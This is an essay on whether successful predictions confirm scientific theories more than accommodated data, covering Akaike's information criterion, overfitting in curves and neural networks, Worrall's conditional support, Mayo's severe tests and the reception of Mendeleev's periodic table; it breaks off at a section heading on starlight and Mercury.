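Suppose a scientist compares the family of straight lines with the family of sixth-degree polynomials, which can change direction up to five times. The best line has a log-likelihood of −12 and two parameters, so it scores −14. The best sixth-degree curve has a log-likelihood of −9.5 and seven parameters, so it scores −16.5. The curve makes the data about 12 times as probable as the line does, but the scientist should expect the line to predict new data better. To score higher than the line, the curve would have to make the data about 150 times as probable as the line does.

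We subtract k because a curve chosen to fit one set of data will usually fit the next set less well. Hitchcock and Sober give an example with one parameter, which Douglas and Magnus quote. Marsha measures the width of her desk and reads 150 centimetres off the tape. If she takes 150 as her estimate, it fits her reading perfectly, though the true width may be 150.4. If her errors follow a bell curve, her estimate will fit that first reading better than the true width does, by half a unit of log-likelihood on average. If she measures the desk again, the same estimate will fit the new reading worse than the true width does, by the same average amount. The fit to the first reading therefore exaggerates the accuracy of her estimate by one unit on average. With plenty of data, each further parameter adds about one more unit.

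Five unnecessary parameters would thus improve the fit by about 2.5 units through noise alone. This is exactly the sixth-degree curve's advantage over the line, so these data provide no evidence that the curve fits a real bend. With ten times as many measurements, the gain from fitting noise would still be about 2.5, but the gain from fitting a real bend would grow roughly tenfold. Scientists can therefore justify more complicated curves as they collect more data.

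The score is right only on average, and only under certain assumptions. The new data must come from the same source as the old and cover the same range, so the score would not strictly apply to the tank's fifth minute, let alone to the moment when the tank overflows. There must also be many more measurements than parameters, and statisticians use a heavier penalty when there are not. Finally, the data must single out one best value for each parameter, and if someone repeated the study many times, the estimates would have to scatter around that value in roughly a bell curve.

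Other statistical approaches balance fit and simplicity differently. In *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy argue that Akaike's score is inadequate for many problems. They prefer a Bayesian method called Minimum Message Length, which favours the theory that allows the shortest coded message stating both the theory and the data. This dispute matters less to the argument about prediction than it does to statisticians, because both methods use the theory and the data regardless of which came first.

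In *Sober as a Judge*, Belot calls it a "ferociously difficult problem" to explain why a theory's simplicity should be any evidence about the world. Forster and Sober avoid part of the problem, because Akaike's score estimates how accurately a model will predict, not how probable it is. Every straight line is also a sixth-degree polynomial whose extra terms are zero, so the claim that the truth is a straight line can't be more probable than the claim that it is some sixth-degree polynomial, but the straight line may still predict more accurately. When Hitchcock and Sober ask whether a prediction confirms a theory more strongly, they mean whether it gives us reason to expect more accurate predictions from the theory in future.

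The score doesn't imply that nature prefers simple laws, either. *Model Selection*, a chapter on Forster and Sober's use of Akaike, argues that no universal principle favours simpler theories and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the case. For the tank, these would include that the readings are noisy and that a tap usually runs steadily.

### Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator

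Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes her theory after seeing only the first part, and then predicts the rest very accurately. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober think that whether we should expect Penny's theory to do better than Annie's in future depends on what else we know.

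If both women propose the same theory, Penny's success makes no difference, because a line that scores −14 will predict equally well whoever drew it. Annie may even be better off if they agree only that the relation is a straight line and each works out the slope from her own data, since Annie had more. A line through the first two tank readings gives a depth of 43 centimetres after five minutes, while the line based on all four gives 49. Penny can catch up by redrawing her line once she has the other readings.

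If Annie and Penny propose different theories, an evaluator who can score both should choose the one with the better score. If Annie proposed the line and Penny the sixth-degree curve, for example, Annie's theory would still be the better choice, even though Penny had predicted part of the data and Annie had predicted none of it. The evaluator also doesn't need Penny's record of prediction, because she can fit each kind of curve to the first part of the data and check how well the fitted curve matches the rest.

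Penny's success is informative when the evaluator doesn't know what the theories are, or how she and Annie arrived at them. Suppose half the scientists in a field balance fit against simplicity and the other half overfit. Suppose also that a balanced theory predicts new data accurately 80 per cent of the time, and an overfitted one 20 per cent. Both kinds of scientist can fit data they already have, so as a simplification, assume that Annie's good fit is no evidence of which kind she is.

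| What the evaluator knows | Probability that the theory is balanced | Probability that its next prediction is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Annie fitted all the data by an unknown method | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penny predicted part of the data by an unknown method | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Either scientist used a method that reliably prevents overfitting | 1.00 | 0.80 |

An evaluator who knows nothing about either woman's method should therefore prefer Penny's theory. But if the evaluator learns that Annie always uses a reliable safeguard against overfitting, and still knows nothing about Penny's method, she should prefer Annie's theory. If she learns that both women use such a safeguard, she has no reason to prefer either theory.

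This makes Hitchcock and Sober weak and local predictivists, because prediction is useful to their evaluator only as a sign that a theorist has not overfitted, and only in some cases. They take no position on how common each case is, which probably varies a good deal between fields. If 95 per cent of the scientists in the example balanced their theories properly, Penny's next prediction would have a 0.79 probability of being accurate and Annie's 0.77.

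Like Maher, Hitchcock and Sober treat a successful prediction as evidence of a good method. But they name one fault that a bad method may have, overfitting, so a scientist who accommodates her data can show that she has avoided it. Marsha's measurement is a harmless accommodation, like the librarian's count of the books on her shelf.

### Lee's objection

A likelihood inequality is a claim that a piece of evidence is more probable on one hypothesis than on another. Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, identifies two such inequalities as the core of Hitchcock and Sober's argument that accurate prediction is evidence of balancing rather than overfitting. He contends that we have no good reason to believe the second inequality, and that the argument has a surprising implication that favours accommodation.

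The numbers for Penny and Annie depend on similar comparisons, which can also fail. One is that a balanced theory is more likely than an overfitted one to predict new data accurately. This is usually true, but it depends on which new data the scientist collects. If the person measuring the tank had tested her cubic at two and a half minutes, it would have given exactly the right depth, 25 centimetres. Douglas and Magnus write that if a scientist makes successful predictions, "we can infer that he has not overfit the data". That is too strong for a single success, though a series of successes at different points would be good evidence.

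If we know only that Annie's theory fits the data well, it is reasonable to assume that the fit is no evidence about whether she has overfitted. If we also know how closely the theory fits and how noisy the data are, the fit can be quite good evidence. Suppose readings are usually wrong by about a centimetre. A theory that misses them by about a centimetre probably balances fit against simplicity, while one that matches every reading exactly may be overfitted. So even without predicting anything, Annie could give an evaluator some evidence that she has not overfitted.

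Quantifying either comparison would require knowing how scientists in a given field build their theories and how often each method succeeds. Hitchcock and Sober's conclusion about the unknown cases is plausible where overfitting is common and hard to see, but mathematics alone can't establish it because it is partly a claim about scientists' habits.

Another limitation, according to Douglas and Magnus, is that the argument covers only inferences from data to phenomena, such as from a tape measure reading to the width of a desk, which is "far from being a theory of anything". Hitchcock and Sober think the argument extends further, because the broad framework of a scientific theory resembles a model. Ptolemy's framework put the earth at the centre and Copernicus's put the sun there, and each left adjustable quantities to settle, such as the sizes and speeds of the circles on which the planets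 moved. The comparison works well for astronomy, where the circles are easy to count, but nobody knows how to count the many adjustable parameters that Freud's theory of repression seems to have.

### Picking the model after seeing the data

Forster and Sober noticed that someone could cheat by treating a single fitted curve as a model in its own right. The sixth-degree curve that fits the data best has a log-likelihood of −9.5. If its seven parameters are fixed at their fitted values, nothing is left to adjust, so k is zero and the score is −9.5, well above the line's −14. The same trick would make the tank's cubic look excellent.

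They called this the sub-family problem, because the cheat replaces a large family of curves with a small part of it chosen using the data. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* notes that Forster and Sober saw it as a problem for any proposal that measures simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters. They answered that a further theorem in Akaike's framework rules out this ad hoc use of the score.

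Informally, the cheat fails because the penalty corrects for the benefit a curve gets from being adjusted to the noise. The sixth-degree curve got that benefit when the scientist chose its seven values to suit the data, and relabelling them as fixed doesn't remove it. If she had proposed the same curve before seeing any data, a k of zero would be correct, and a log-likelihood of −9.5 would be impressive.

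This complicates the claim that an evaluator who can score a theory need not care about its history. The score depends on k, the number of adjustable parameters, and she can't always determine k from the finished theory. A published curve with every number filled in might have come from a family with seven adjustable parameters or from one with none. She has to know what the alternatives were, and one way to find out is to ask what the theorist did.

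Sometimes she can manage without asking. If the curve follows from principles that scientists accept on other grounds, as Einstein's value for Mercury followed from his equations, she can see that nobody needed the data to fix it. If its seven numbers have no source other than the data, she should count all seven as adjustable, just as Howson divided the prior probability of a flexible theory among its versions. The difficult cases lie between these. A theorist may have tried a dozen sets of principles and published the one that fitted, each of them respectable and none with a visible parameter. A successful prediction of data she hadn't seen would be valuable then, because her unreported attempts could not have adjusted the theory to fit them. (Researchers who search hundreds of variables for a correlation create a similar problem, which Mayo has studied.)

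### Cross-validation

Penny's advantage comes from testing her theory on data she did not use to build it. Annie can do much the same by setting aside some of the data she already has. In cross-validation, a scientist fits a curve to part of the data, checks it against the rest, and then repeats this with a different part left out.

The tank readings show how it works. One rule for fitting them is to draw the best straight line, and another is to draw the lowest-degree polynomial that passes through every available reading. If we leave out the reading at four minutes and apply both rules to the other three, the line gives 40.3 centimetres and the polynomial gives 47. The actual reading was 39. When each of the four readings is left out in turn, the line is off by 1.5 centimetres on average and the polynomial by 5.3. The person with the ruler can therefore learn to prefer the line without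 waiting for the fifth minute or counting parameters. The statistician Mervyn Stone showed in 1977 that, in large samples, leaving out one observation at a time tends to favour the same models as Akaike's score.

The readings left out in cross-validation have use-novelty but not temporal novelty, so the method's success supports the view that use-novelty is what matters. It also shows that prediction in the everyday sense is not the only protection against overfitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Peterson's 2019 argument that Hitchcock and Sober's approach can yield advice for psychologists about cross-validation and replication.

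But data kept aside are only useful while they have no influence on the choice of theory. In their lecture notes on machine learning, Murray and Onken (2019) compare polynomials of different degrees. A quadratic is too simple for their data, and a ninth-degree curve clearly overfits. They fit the curves to one set of data, choose between them using a second (the validation set), and use a third (the test set) to report how well the chosen curve is likely to do. They warn against evaluating many alternatives on the test set, because picking the one that does best is a way of starting to fit the test set too.

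Setting data aside is harder for a person than for a computer. A curve-fitting program has no access to readings that its user leaves out, but a theorist who has already looked at all the data can't easily forget some of them, so Gardner's worry about unconscious tailoring applies to her. Setting data aside also can't reveal a fault that affects all the data alike. If the ruler had lost its first two centimetres, every reading would be too high by the same amount. The line would pass cross-validation just as easily, but someone who tested it with a different ruler would notice the error.

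### Neural networks that fit the noise

Counting parameters is a poor guide to overfitting in large neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A network's parameters are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels. The networks learned the shuffled labels almost perfectly, so they were flexible enough to fit pure noise. Yet networks of the same design, trained on the correct labels, also fitted their examples almost perfectly and recognised new pictures well.

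Akaike's score would badly underestimate how well such a network predicts. Suppose a network with a million parameters learns the labels of 50,000 pictures, each showing one of ten kinds of object. Even if it gives every correct label a probability of 1, so that its log-likelihood is zero, it scores −1,000,000. A rule that ignores the pictures and gives each kind of object a probability of one in ten has no parameters and scores about −115,000, which implies that the rule should predict better than the network.

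This shows that the number of parameters is not a good general measure of how badly a model will overfit. It doesn't refute Akaike's theorem, whose assumptions fail here because the network has far more parameters than examples and many different parameter settings fit equally well.

An exact fit need not make predictions much worse. In the tank example, a graph could follow the best straight line everywhere except for a tiny spike at each of the four moments when someone took a reading. It would pass through every reading, noise included, and still give sensible depths at almost every other moment. A cubic can't do this, because only one cubic passes through four given points. A model with many more parameters than data points can fit the data exactly with countless curves, some of them smooth nearly everywhere. Mikhail Belkin and others found that as they enlarged certain models, the errors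 on new data rose to a peak when the model was just large enough to fit every example, then fell as the model grew further. The way a network is trained seems to lead it towards solutions that predict new data better, though researchers only partly understand why.

*What is overfitting* (2021) relates these findings to the dispute over accommodation and the null support thesis. It distinguishes two concepts of overfitting and holds that harmless cases are puzzling only under the concept that leads us to expect simpler models to predict better. It also warns against removing the puzzle merely by insisting on the other concept. The warning is reasonable because the old expectation was useful. Someone who saw a seven-parameter curve pass through seven noisy points could be fairly sure it would predict badly, but seeing a network fit its training examples exactly doesn't justify the same conclusion.

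This is less of a problem for Hitchcock and Sober's main idea than for the score. They held that success on unused data matters when an evaluator can't otherwise tell whether a theory has been overfitted. She often can tell when a curve is fitted to a few dozen measurements, but she may have every parameter and training example of a large network and still have no formula for reliably estimating how well it will do on new cases. The obvious way to find out is then to test it on examples left out of its training, whether or not its outputs count as predictions in the philosophers' sense. If its makers have already trained it on all the examples they have, she must either have them train another without some of the data, which can be very expensive, or wait for new data.

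## Worrall and Mayo: how the evidence bears on the theory

Akaike's score depends on how many quantities a theorist used the data to set. Scientists can ask a similar question about theories that are not curves. Worrall came to ask which parts of a theory scientists needed the data to settle. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks how easily the method that led to a hypothesis could have led to a false one. Both think that how a theorist used the data matters only because it affects how the data bear on the theory.

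### Conditional and unconditional support

Worrall divides a theory into a core idea and the more specific assumptions that scientists add to it. Following the physicist Pierre Duhem, he holds that a core idea has no observable consequences by itself. As with Lakatos's protective belt, scientists can choose the added assumptions so that almost any core idea fits the facts. In a passage that Votsis quotes in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Worrall complains that if fitting the facts were all that mattered, we would have no empirical reason to prefer one core idea to another.

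His favourite example is the yellow light of a sodium lamp. A nineteenth-century physicist who accepts that light consists of waves wants to know this light's wavelength. The wave theory leaves it open, and guessing would be hopeless. So she shines the light through two narrow slits, and a row of bright and dark bands, called fringes, appears on a screen. The wave theory entails that:

λ = dX ÷ √(X² + D²)

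Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between the slits, D is the distance from the slits to the screen, and X is the distance from the central bright fringe to the next one. If the slits are 0.2 millimetres apart, the screen is 1,000 millimetres away and the next fringe is 2.95 millimetres from the centre, the wavelength is 0.00059 millimetres.

For anyone who already accepts the wave theory, the measured spacing virtually proves the version with that wavelength. But it is no reason to accept the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would only have led the physicist to a different wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support.

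She now shines the same light through a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide. With the wavelength fixed, the theory entails that the first dark band will be 5.9 millimetres from the centre, and she has nothing left to adjust. If the band is there, the result gives unconditional support, which means it supports the core idea as well as the specific version.

Suppose she initially gives the wave theory a probability of 0.5 and thinks that, if it is true, a hundred wavelengths are equally likely. Each version of the theory then has a probability of 0.005. If the spacing she observes was as likely under other theories of light as under the wave theory, it raises the probability of the matching version to 0.5 and rules out the other 99, while the probability of the wave theory as a whole stays at 0.5. Now suppose that, if light did not consist of waves, the dark band had only a one in 20 chance of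 being in the right place. Finding it there raises the probability of both the wave theory and its surviving version to 0.95.

Worrall says that data used to fix a parameter give the core idea no support. In the two-slit example, this holds only because the fringe spacing was equally likely on the other theories. In Howson's example, the fitted fact lowered the probability of the flexible theory as a whole, because a rival had entailed that fact exactly. The two-slit experiment also shows that there are regular fringes, which waves of any wavelength would produce, so one experiment can provide both kinds of support.

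The version of creationism in which God drew the fossils in the rocks has conditional support too. Worrall grants that the fossils are a very good reason to prefer it to other versions. But someone who gives creationism a probability of one in a thousand can't give this version a higher probability, however many fossils it accounts for. The physicist's theory is better supported because she had other evidence that light consists of waves.

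A theory with only conditional support can also gain support for its core idea later. Fresnel and Arago found that the fringes disappear if the light from the two slits is polarised in opposite ways. Wave theorists concluded that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, rather than along it as they had thought. The fringe result gave sceptics no further reason to believe in waves. But William Rowan Hamilton then worked out what the revised theory implied about light in certain crystals, and Humphrey Lloyd's experiments confirmed his prediction. The crystals had played no part in the revision, so Lloyd's results supported the core idea that light is a wave.

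### Facts that follow from the core idea

Some facts follow directly from a theory's core idea, without scientists first adjusting the theory to fit them. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it moves backwards for some weeks, which astronomers call retrograde motion. Ptolemy explained this by proposing that Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves around the earth, and he chose the circle's size and speed to match the observed motion. Copernicus proposed that the earth and Mars both circle the sun. The earth moves faster on a smaller orbit, so it regularly overtakes Mars, which then appears to move backwards, as a slower car does when seen from a faster one.

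Worrall counts retrograde motion as a genuine prediction of Copernicus's theory, although people had known about it for centuries. It supports the idea that the planets circle the sun, but gives only conditional support to Ptolemy's version of an earth-centred system. The prediction covers only the fact that a planet such as Mars appears to turn back, because Copernicus had to add small circles of his own to get the exact positions right.

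The white spot in the shadow of a round disk is similar. Every point on the disk's rim is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so waves that bend around the rim arrive there in step and reinforce each other, whatever their wavelength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall thinks the spot was such strong evidence because it followed naturally from the idea that light is a wave, and that it didn't matter in itself that the spot had been unknown. He says the same of the pattern at a straight edge, which Fresnel already knew about.

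"Follows naturally" is the least exact part of this account. Worrall admits that even Copernicus's core idea doesn't strictly entail retrograde motion. Mars might sit on a small circle that moves only when the earth is overtaking it, and by exactly enough to hide the effect. He calls this assumption monstrous, and surely it is, but he offers no rule for telling natural assumptions from monstrous ones. He values unconditional support because it would be a miracle if a theory got such facts right while being entirely mistaken. But he concludes only that the theory is probably "along the right lines", since the history of science contains many successful theories that turned out to be false.

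### Needed, not used

Worrall's answer to Musgrave's example of the two physicists is to ask whether anyone needed a fact to construct the theory.

Suppose one physicist uses the two-slit experiment to work out the wavelength of sodium light and then predicts the one-slit result, while another does the reverse. Both have the same theory, and both can see that it needs one result to fix the wavelength and then predicts the other. In Worrall's scoring, the wave theory gets one point. A theory that entailed both results without taking any values from the data would get two, and a particle theory that needed a separate adjustment for each result would get none.

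Whether a theorist used a piece of evidence doesn't settle whether the theory needed it. Suppose someone guesses the exact wavelength without using the fringe spacing. The wave theory gave her no reason to choose that value, so the spacing still doesn't support the theory's core idea. Another physicist may use a measurement to set a quantity without noticing that his theory's principles already fix it. He didn't need the measurement, so it supports the theory unconditionally. What the theorist did is therefore only a clue to what the theory needed, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Worrall as a weak predictivist.

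Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, builds on this account and drops novelty. He argues that evaluators should look at how well a theory itself predicts, including how specific its predictions are and how wide a range of facts they cover. This proposal fits Worrall's examples well, but it assumes that evaluators can tell what a theory predicts without relying on its author's record.

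### Severe tests

In Mayo's account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, illustrates this with her logic class's average score on the SAT, an American university entrance test. She adds up the scores, divides by the number of students and gets 1121. Like the range proposed in Howson's urn example, this figure was bound to fit the data. But the method gives a wrong average only if she makes a mistake, so the hypothesis that the average is 1121 has passed as severe a test as possible. Mayo concludes that "what matters is not whether passing is assured but whether erroneous passing is".

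Searching for correlations can have the opposite result. In 1959 the statistician Leslie Kish described a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. The researchers found several high correlations, but they had looked at so many pairs that some were likely to be correlated by chance, even if upbringing had no effect on later behaviour. Mayo denies that a correlation picked out in this way has passed a severe test.

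Mayo (2008) gives a similar numerical example in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*. Researchers compare breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 characteristics and report only the most striking difference, in psychological problems. A difference that large would occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time in any one characteristic. But the probability of finding at least one among 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, even if feeding affects none of them. The severity of the test is therefore only about 0.36, whereas it would have been 0.95 if the researchers had named psychological problems beforehand and tested nothing else.

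Searching doesn't always weaken the evidence. If a caretaker tries 20 keys before one opens a door, his 19 failures are no reason to doubt that he has found the right key, because wrong keys hardly ever turn. The researchers' failed attempts do matter, because each attempt had a one in 20 chance of succeeding by luck.

Keynes would have said that naming the characteristic first helps only if the researchers had a reason for naming it. Suppose one in 20 of the connections researchers look for is real, and they always detect the real ones. Out of 400 connections, they will find all 20 real ones and, by chance, 19 of the other 380. A correlation they find is therefore about as likely as not to be real, whether they searched for it or picked it at random beforehand. The 19 comparisons that found no correlation are also evidence, since one success in 20 is what chance alone would produce and suggests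 that real connections are rare in this field.

Mayo would reply that we seldom know how many of the connections researchers look for are real, but we can calculate how often a search will turn up something by chance. She also thinks such error rates matter in cases where Bayesians say they don't. A researcher who keeps collecting data until a result looks significant is certain to get one eventually, even if there is no effect. Mayo (2025) notes that the Bayes factor, a form of likelihood ratio, is the same whether or not the researcher collected data this way.

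By the same test, a rescued theory's fit with the data is no evidence for it if its supporters would have rescued it whatever the data showed. But some rescues are sound. One set of photographs from the 1919 eclipse seemed to contradict Einstein, and astronomers discarded it on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo holds that this explanation itself passed a severe test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudson argued in 2003 that there had been legitimate reasons to question the explanation, and Mayo replied that the photographs were suspect enough to discard.

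### Hitchcock and Sober's charge

Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo needs two notions of severity to approve of the class average and condemn the search for correlations. They returned to the example of Marsha, who believes her desk is within a centimetre of 150 centimetres wide.

We could assess severity in two ways, but neither gives the right answer for both Marsha's desk and the hypothesis about psychological problems. The first is to ask how likely Marsha was to propose some width that fitted her reading if her desk is not that wide. She was certain to, so by this standard her careful measurement is worthless. The second is to hold her hypothesis fixed and ask how likely she was to get a reading that fits 150 centimetres if the desk is some other width. That is very unlikely, so her hypothesis passes. But the hypothesis about psychological problems also passes, because a difference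 that large in that one characteristic had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring if feeding has no effect on it.

Mayo calls this a false dilemma. She asks how probable it is that the whole procedure, including the choice of hypothesis, would lead to a false conclusion. Marsha's procedure rarely would. If her desk had been 200 centimetres wide, she would have said so, and Mayo says this is what we want from a measurement. The search for differences would lead to a false conclusion 64 per cent of the time if all 20 differences were due to chance. Mayo insists that the definition is the same in both cases and only the calculation changes, because the procedures differ.

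This is a good answer for these examples, but it depends heavily on how we describe the procedure, and the definition doesn't specify which comparisons to count. If the researchers had run five such studies and published one, we could count 100 comparisons instead of 20, and the probability of at least one chance finding would be over 99 per cent.

### Where they disagree

Worrall thinks it odd to say that Mayo tested a hypothesis about her class's average score. He argues that adding up the scores and dividing demonstrates the average, while a real test must have some possible outcome that contradicts the theory. He also sees no sense in asking how probable the fit would be if the average were not 1121, since those scores can't have any other average. Mayo can reply that severity describes the method, so we can sensibly ask how often averaging gives a wrong answer. They agree that the scores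 establish the average, so they mostly disagree about the word "test".

Worrall's objection about sodium light is more serious. The version of the wave theory with the fitted wavelength was bound to match the fringe spacing whether or not light consists of waves, so by Mayo's standard it has not passed a severe test. Yet the spacing is clearly good evidence of something. Mayo's account can deal with this if we separate two claims. The physicist has severely tested the claim that the wavelength is 0.00059 millimetres if light is a wave, but has not tested the claim that light is a wave, which is also Worrall's verdict.

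Mayo titled a 2010 reply to Worrall "An Ad Hoc Save of a Theory of Adhocness?", which suggests that she saw conditional support as an ad hoc fix for his earlier rule against using the same data twice. Conditional support does rescue the rule, but it also explains why people can regard the fringe spacing as excellent evidence for one claim and no evidence for another.

They differ more deeply over whether the method used to produce a theory can affect how well the evidence supports the finished theory. Worrall's motto is "same evidence, same theory, same confirmation". Mayo holds that the same hypothesis can deserve different verdicts if a careful method produced it in one case and a careless one in another. In the earlier example, a theorist tries a dozen sets of principles and publishes the only one that yields some known fact without adjustment. The theorist did not need the fact to fix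 any part of the finished theory, so by Worrall's standard it gives unconditional support. Mayo would ask how often such a search turns up a false idea that works equally well. This question hardly matters for retrograde motion, because astronomers had very few core ideas to choose from, but it matters a great deal in a field where plausible ideas are easy to come up with.

Worrall says little about cases like Kish's because he deliberately concentrates on theories that entail their evidence, but his account extends to them fairly naturally. If we already knew that exactly one feature of upbringing affected one later trait, the strongest correlation would be a reasonable guide to which ones they were. The correlations would then give support conditional on there being exactly one such effect, but the study gives no evidence for that assumption.

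### What an evaluator has to know

An evaluator applying Worrall's account has to understand the theory well enough to separate its core idea from the additions, and to see which quantities the core leaves open and what other evidence supports it. Worrall stresses that she doesn't need the theorist's diaries. She can work most of this out from the equations in a mature science such as optics, but people in a younger field may not agree on what the core idea is, let alone which additions are natural.

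On Mayo's account, an evaluator needs to know how the researchers chose their hypothesis, what else they could have reported and how often their procedure would mislead them. The published result may contain none of this. A paper that reports one correlation looks the same whether the researchers examined one pair of variables or 500. Mayo accepts that severity can't always be calculated, but she puts the burden of proof on the researchers, so an evaluator who can't find out how they searched has grounds to doubt the result.

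## What the history of science shows

Worrall and Mayo mainly asked how scientists should weigh evidence, while historians have tried to find out how scientists actually weigh it. Most of the historical research is about forecasts, meaning predictions of things that nobody knew at the time, because it is easier to date a discovery than to find out what evidence a theorist used to build a theory. This research provides evidence on whether scientists gave forecasts extra credit and whether the forecasts deserved it.

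### Mendeleev's missing elements

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that similar properties recurred at regular intervals. To keep similar elements together, he had to leave gaps. In a paper of 1871 he described three of the missing elements in detail and named them eka-aluminium, eka-boron and eka-silicon. Chemists discovered the first, now called gallium, in 1875, the second, scandium, in 1879, and the third, germanium, in 1886. The Royal Society in London gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, when chemists had found only two of the three.

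Maher took the reception of Mendeleev's periodic table as evidence that scientists are predictivists. According to him, chemists were sceptical of Mendeleev's predictions in 1871, grew much more confident after the discovery of gallium, and were expecting the third predicted element, eka-silicon, by the time it was found. The 1871 table covered 62 elements, and gallium and scandium brought the total to 64. If a predicted element counts for no more than a known one, these two additions should hardly have changed anyone's mind about eka-silicon. Maher concluded that they impressed chemists because Mendeleev had predicted them.

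Chemists had reason to be sceptical at first, because others had looked for numerical patterns among the elements without much success. When John Newlands presented such a pattern to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order.

But Maher's argument depends on a rise in confidence, and Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, found little sign of one. Maher's only evidence for it was the medal, which the Royal Society gave jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had produced essentially the same table but had not predicted any new elements. In its citation, the Society praised the "marvellous regularity" in the properties of known elements and did not mention the new ones.

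Scerri and Worrall also doubt that there was a period of scepticism for the forecasts to end. Mendeleev's first table, in 1869, already had question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70, close to the actual weights of scandium, gallium and germanium, and a German translation of the paper appeared almost at once. Nor did everyone take the discovery of germanium for granted once gallium had been found. In 1877, before scandium was discovered, the chemist William Crookes was looking forward to the discovery of eka-silicon (germanium) for "the light which it must throw upon the theory in question". He evidently thought the test could still go either way.

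### What chemists wrote about the periodic law

In 1996 the historian Stephen Brush offered much better evidence from chemistry journals and textbooks, mostly American and British. He concluded that Mendeleev's periodic law had attracted little attention until chemists began to find the elements it predicted. He thought many chemists gave the law more credit for a predicted element than for a known one, "but not thirty-one times as much", the ratio needed for two predictions to count as much as 62 known elements.

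Brush found 197 journal articles from 1871 to 1890 that mentioned the periodic law, and 65 of them mentioned the successful forecasts. Of 244 textbooks, 76 mentioned the law and 43 of those mentioned the forecasts. Scerri and Worrall think these figures count against Brush, since an author who had accepted the law because of its forecasts would surely have mentioned them.

This silence is weak evidence, however. A chemist who uses the table to organise a textbook may see no need to explain why he believes in it. The forecasts concerned at most three of the more than 60 elements, yet over half of the textbooks that presented the law singled them out, including 24 of the 32 published from 1886 to 1890. Textbook writers clearly found the forecasts remarkable, but the counts don't show whether they thought the forecasts were especially strong evidence or just a good story.

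Brush also ranked chemists' reasons for accepting the law. The most important was that it described the known elements well, the next was that it had led to corrections of their atomic weights, and the third was that it forecast new elements. Scerri and Worrall see a conflict between this ranking and Brush's claim that the law attracted little attention before gallium. They suggest he must mean that each forecast counted for more than each known element, but that the known elements counted for more in total. If a forecast were worth ten known elements, two forecasts would be worth 20, well short of the 62 known elements. This would make chemists predictivists, but less extreme ones than Maher supposed.

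Mendeleev's corrections to atomic weights are hard to classify as either prediction or accommodation. Chemists calculated an element's atomic weight by multiplying its combining weight (the weight that combines with a fixed amount of hydrogen) by its valence (roughly the number of bonds its atoms form). Beryllium's combining weight was about 4.6. Most chemists thought its valence was three, which gave an atomic weight of about 14, but Mendeleev's table had no room for such an element there. He proposed a valence of two and a weight of about 9, which put beryllium between lithium and boron. Chemists later confirmed this by studying beryllium chloride as a gas. He also correctly doubled the accepted atomic weight of uranium, from 120 to 240.

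The philosopher Samuel Schindler, in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, counts these corrections as predictions because nobody knew how they would turn out. Mendeleev thought that the correction of beryllium's atomic weight was as important for the periodic law as the discovery of scandium. In Schindler's view, such successes mattered because they showed that the order Mendeleev saw among the elements was real. This is persuasive, because a table arranged merely to suit the accepted weights would not have helped Mendeleev find out which of them were wrong.

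Mendeleev also made many predictions that failed. Scerri and Worrall cite a list of nine forecasts besides his three famous successes; five succeeded and four failed. In 1904 he was sure there were elements lighter than hydrogen, and he calculated an atomic weight of 0.17 for one of them, which he called newtonium. No such elements exist. Most of these failures came to light too late to influence chemists in the 1880s, but judging his method by the three famous successes alone makes it look more reliable than it was.

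### Barnes's reading

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes argues that Mendeleev's forecasts confirmed the background beliefs, about chemistry and about method, that had led him to make them, which the known elements could not do. Mendeleev believed that the periodic law was a law of nature, so he was willing to contradict accepted measurements. Meyer thought it would be rash to change atomic weights on so uncertain a basis. When the missing elements were found, chemists had evidence that Mendeleev's confidence was well founded.

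Mendeleev and Meyer had nearly the same table and differed mainly in how far they trusted it. On Barnes's account, the discoveries of elements Mendeleev had predicted should have made chemists trust his judgement more than Meyer's. But the Royal Society honoured them equally, for the regularity both had found. Barnes may still be right about other chemists, who had to decide whether looking for patterns was worth their time.

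Barnes also complained that Scerri and Worrall had not justified predictivism philosophically in this case. Scerri replied in *Response to Barnes's critique of Scerri and Worrall* that they had not been defending predictivism, and had argued instead that accommodation was about as important as prediction. But the accommodations they rank with forecasts are known facts that a theory explains without special adjustment, which count as predictions under use-novelty, so their objection is to temporal novelty. The discoverer of gallium, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, had not heard of Mendeleev's forecast and could easily have found the element in 1868, before the forecast was made. Scerri and Worrall think it would be bizarre if gallium had supported the periodic law less in that case.

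They also give considerable weight to argon, a gas that had no place in the original table and for which chemists eventually added a new column. But argon was discovered in 1894, and most new British and American chemistry textbooks already presented the periodic law by 1890, so argon can't explain why the textbook writers had accepted the law.

Chemists' reasons for favoring Mendeleev's system may also have varied by country. Kragh (2011), in *The Periodic Table in a National Context*, found that many Danish chemists were attracted to it mainly because of its predictions of new elements.

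### Starlight and Mercury

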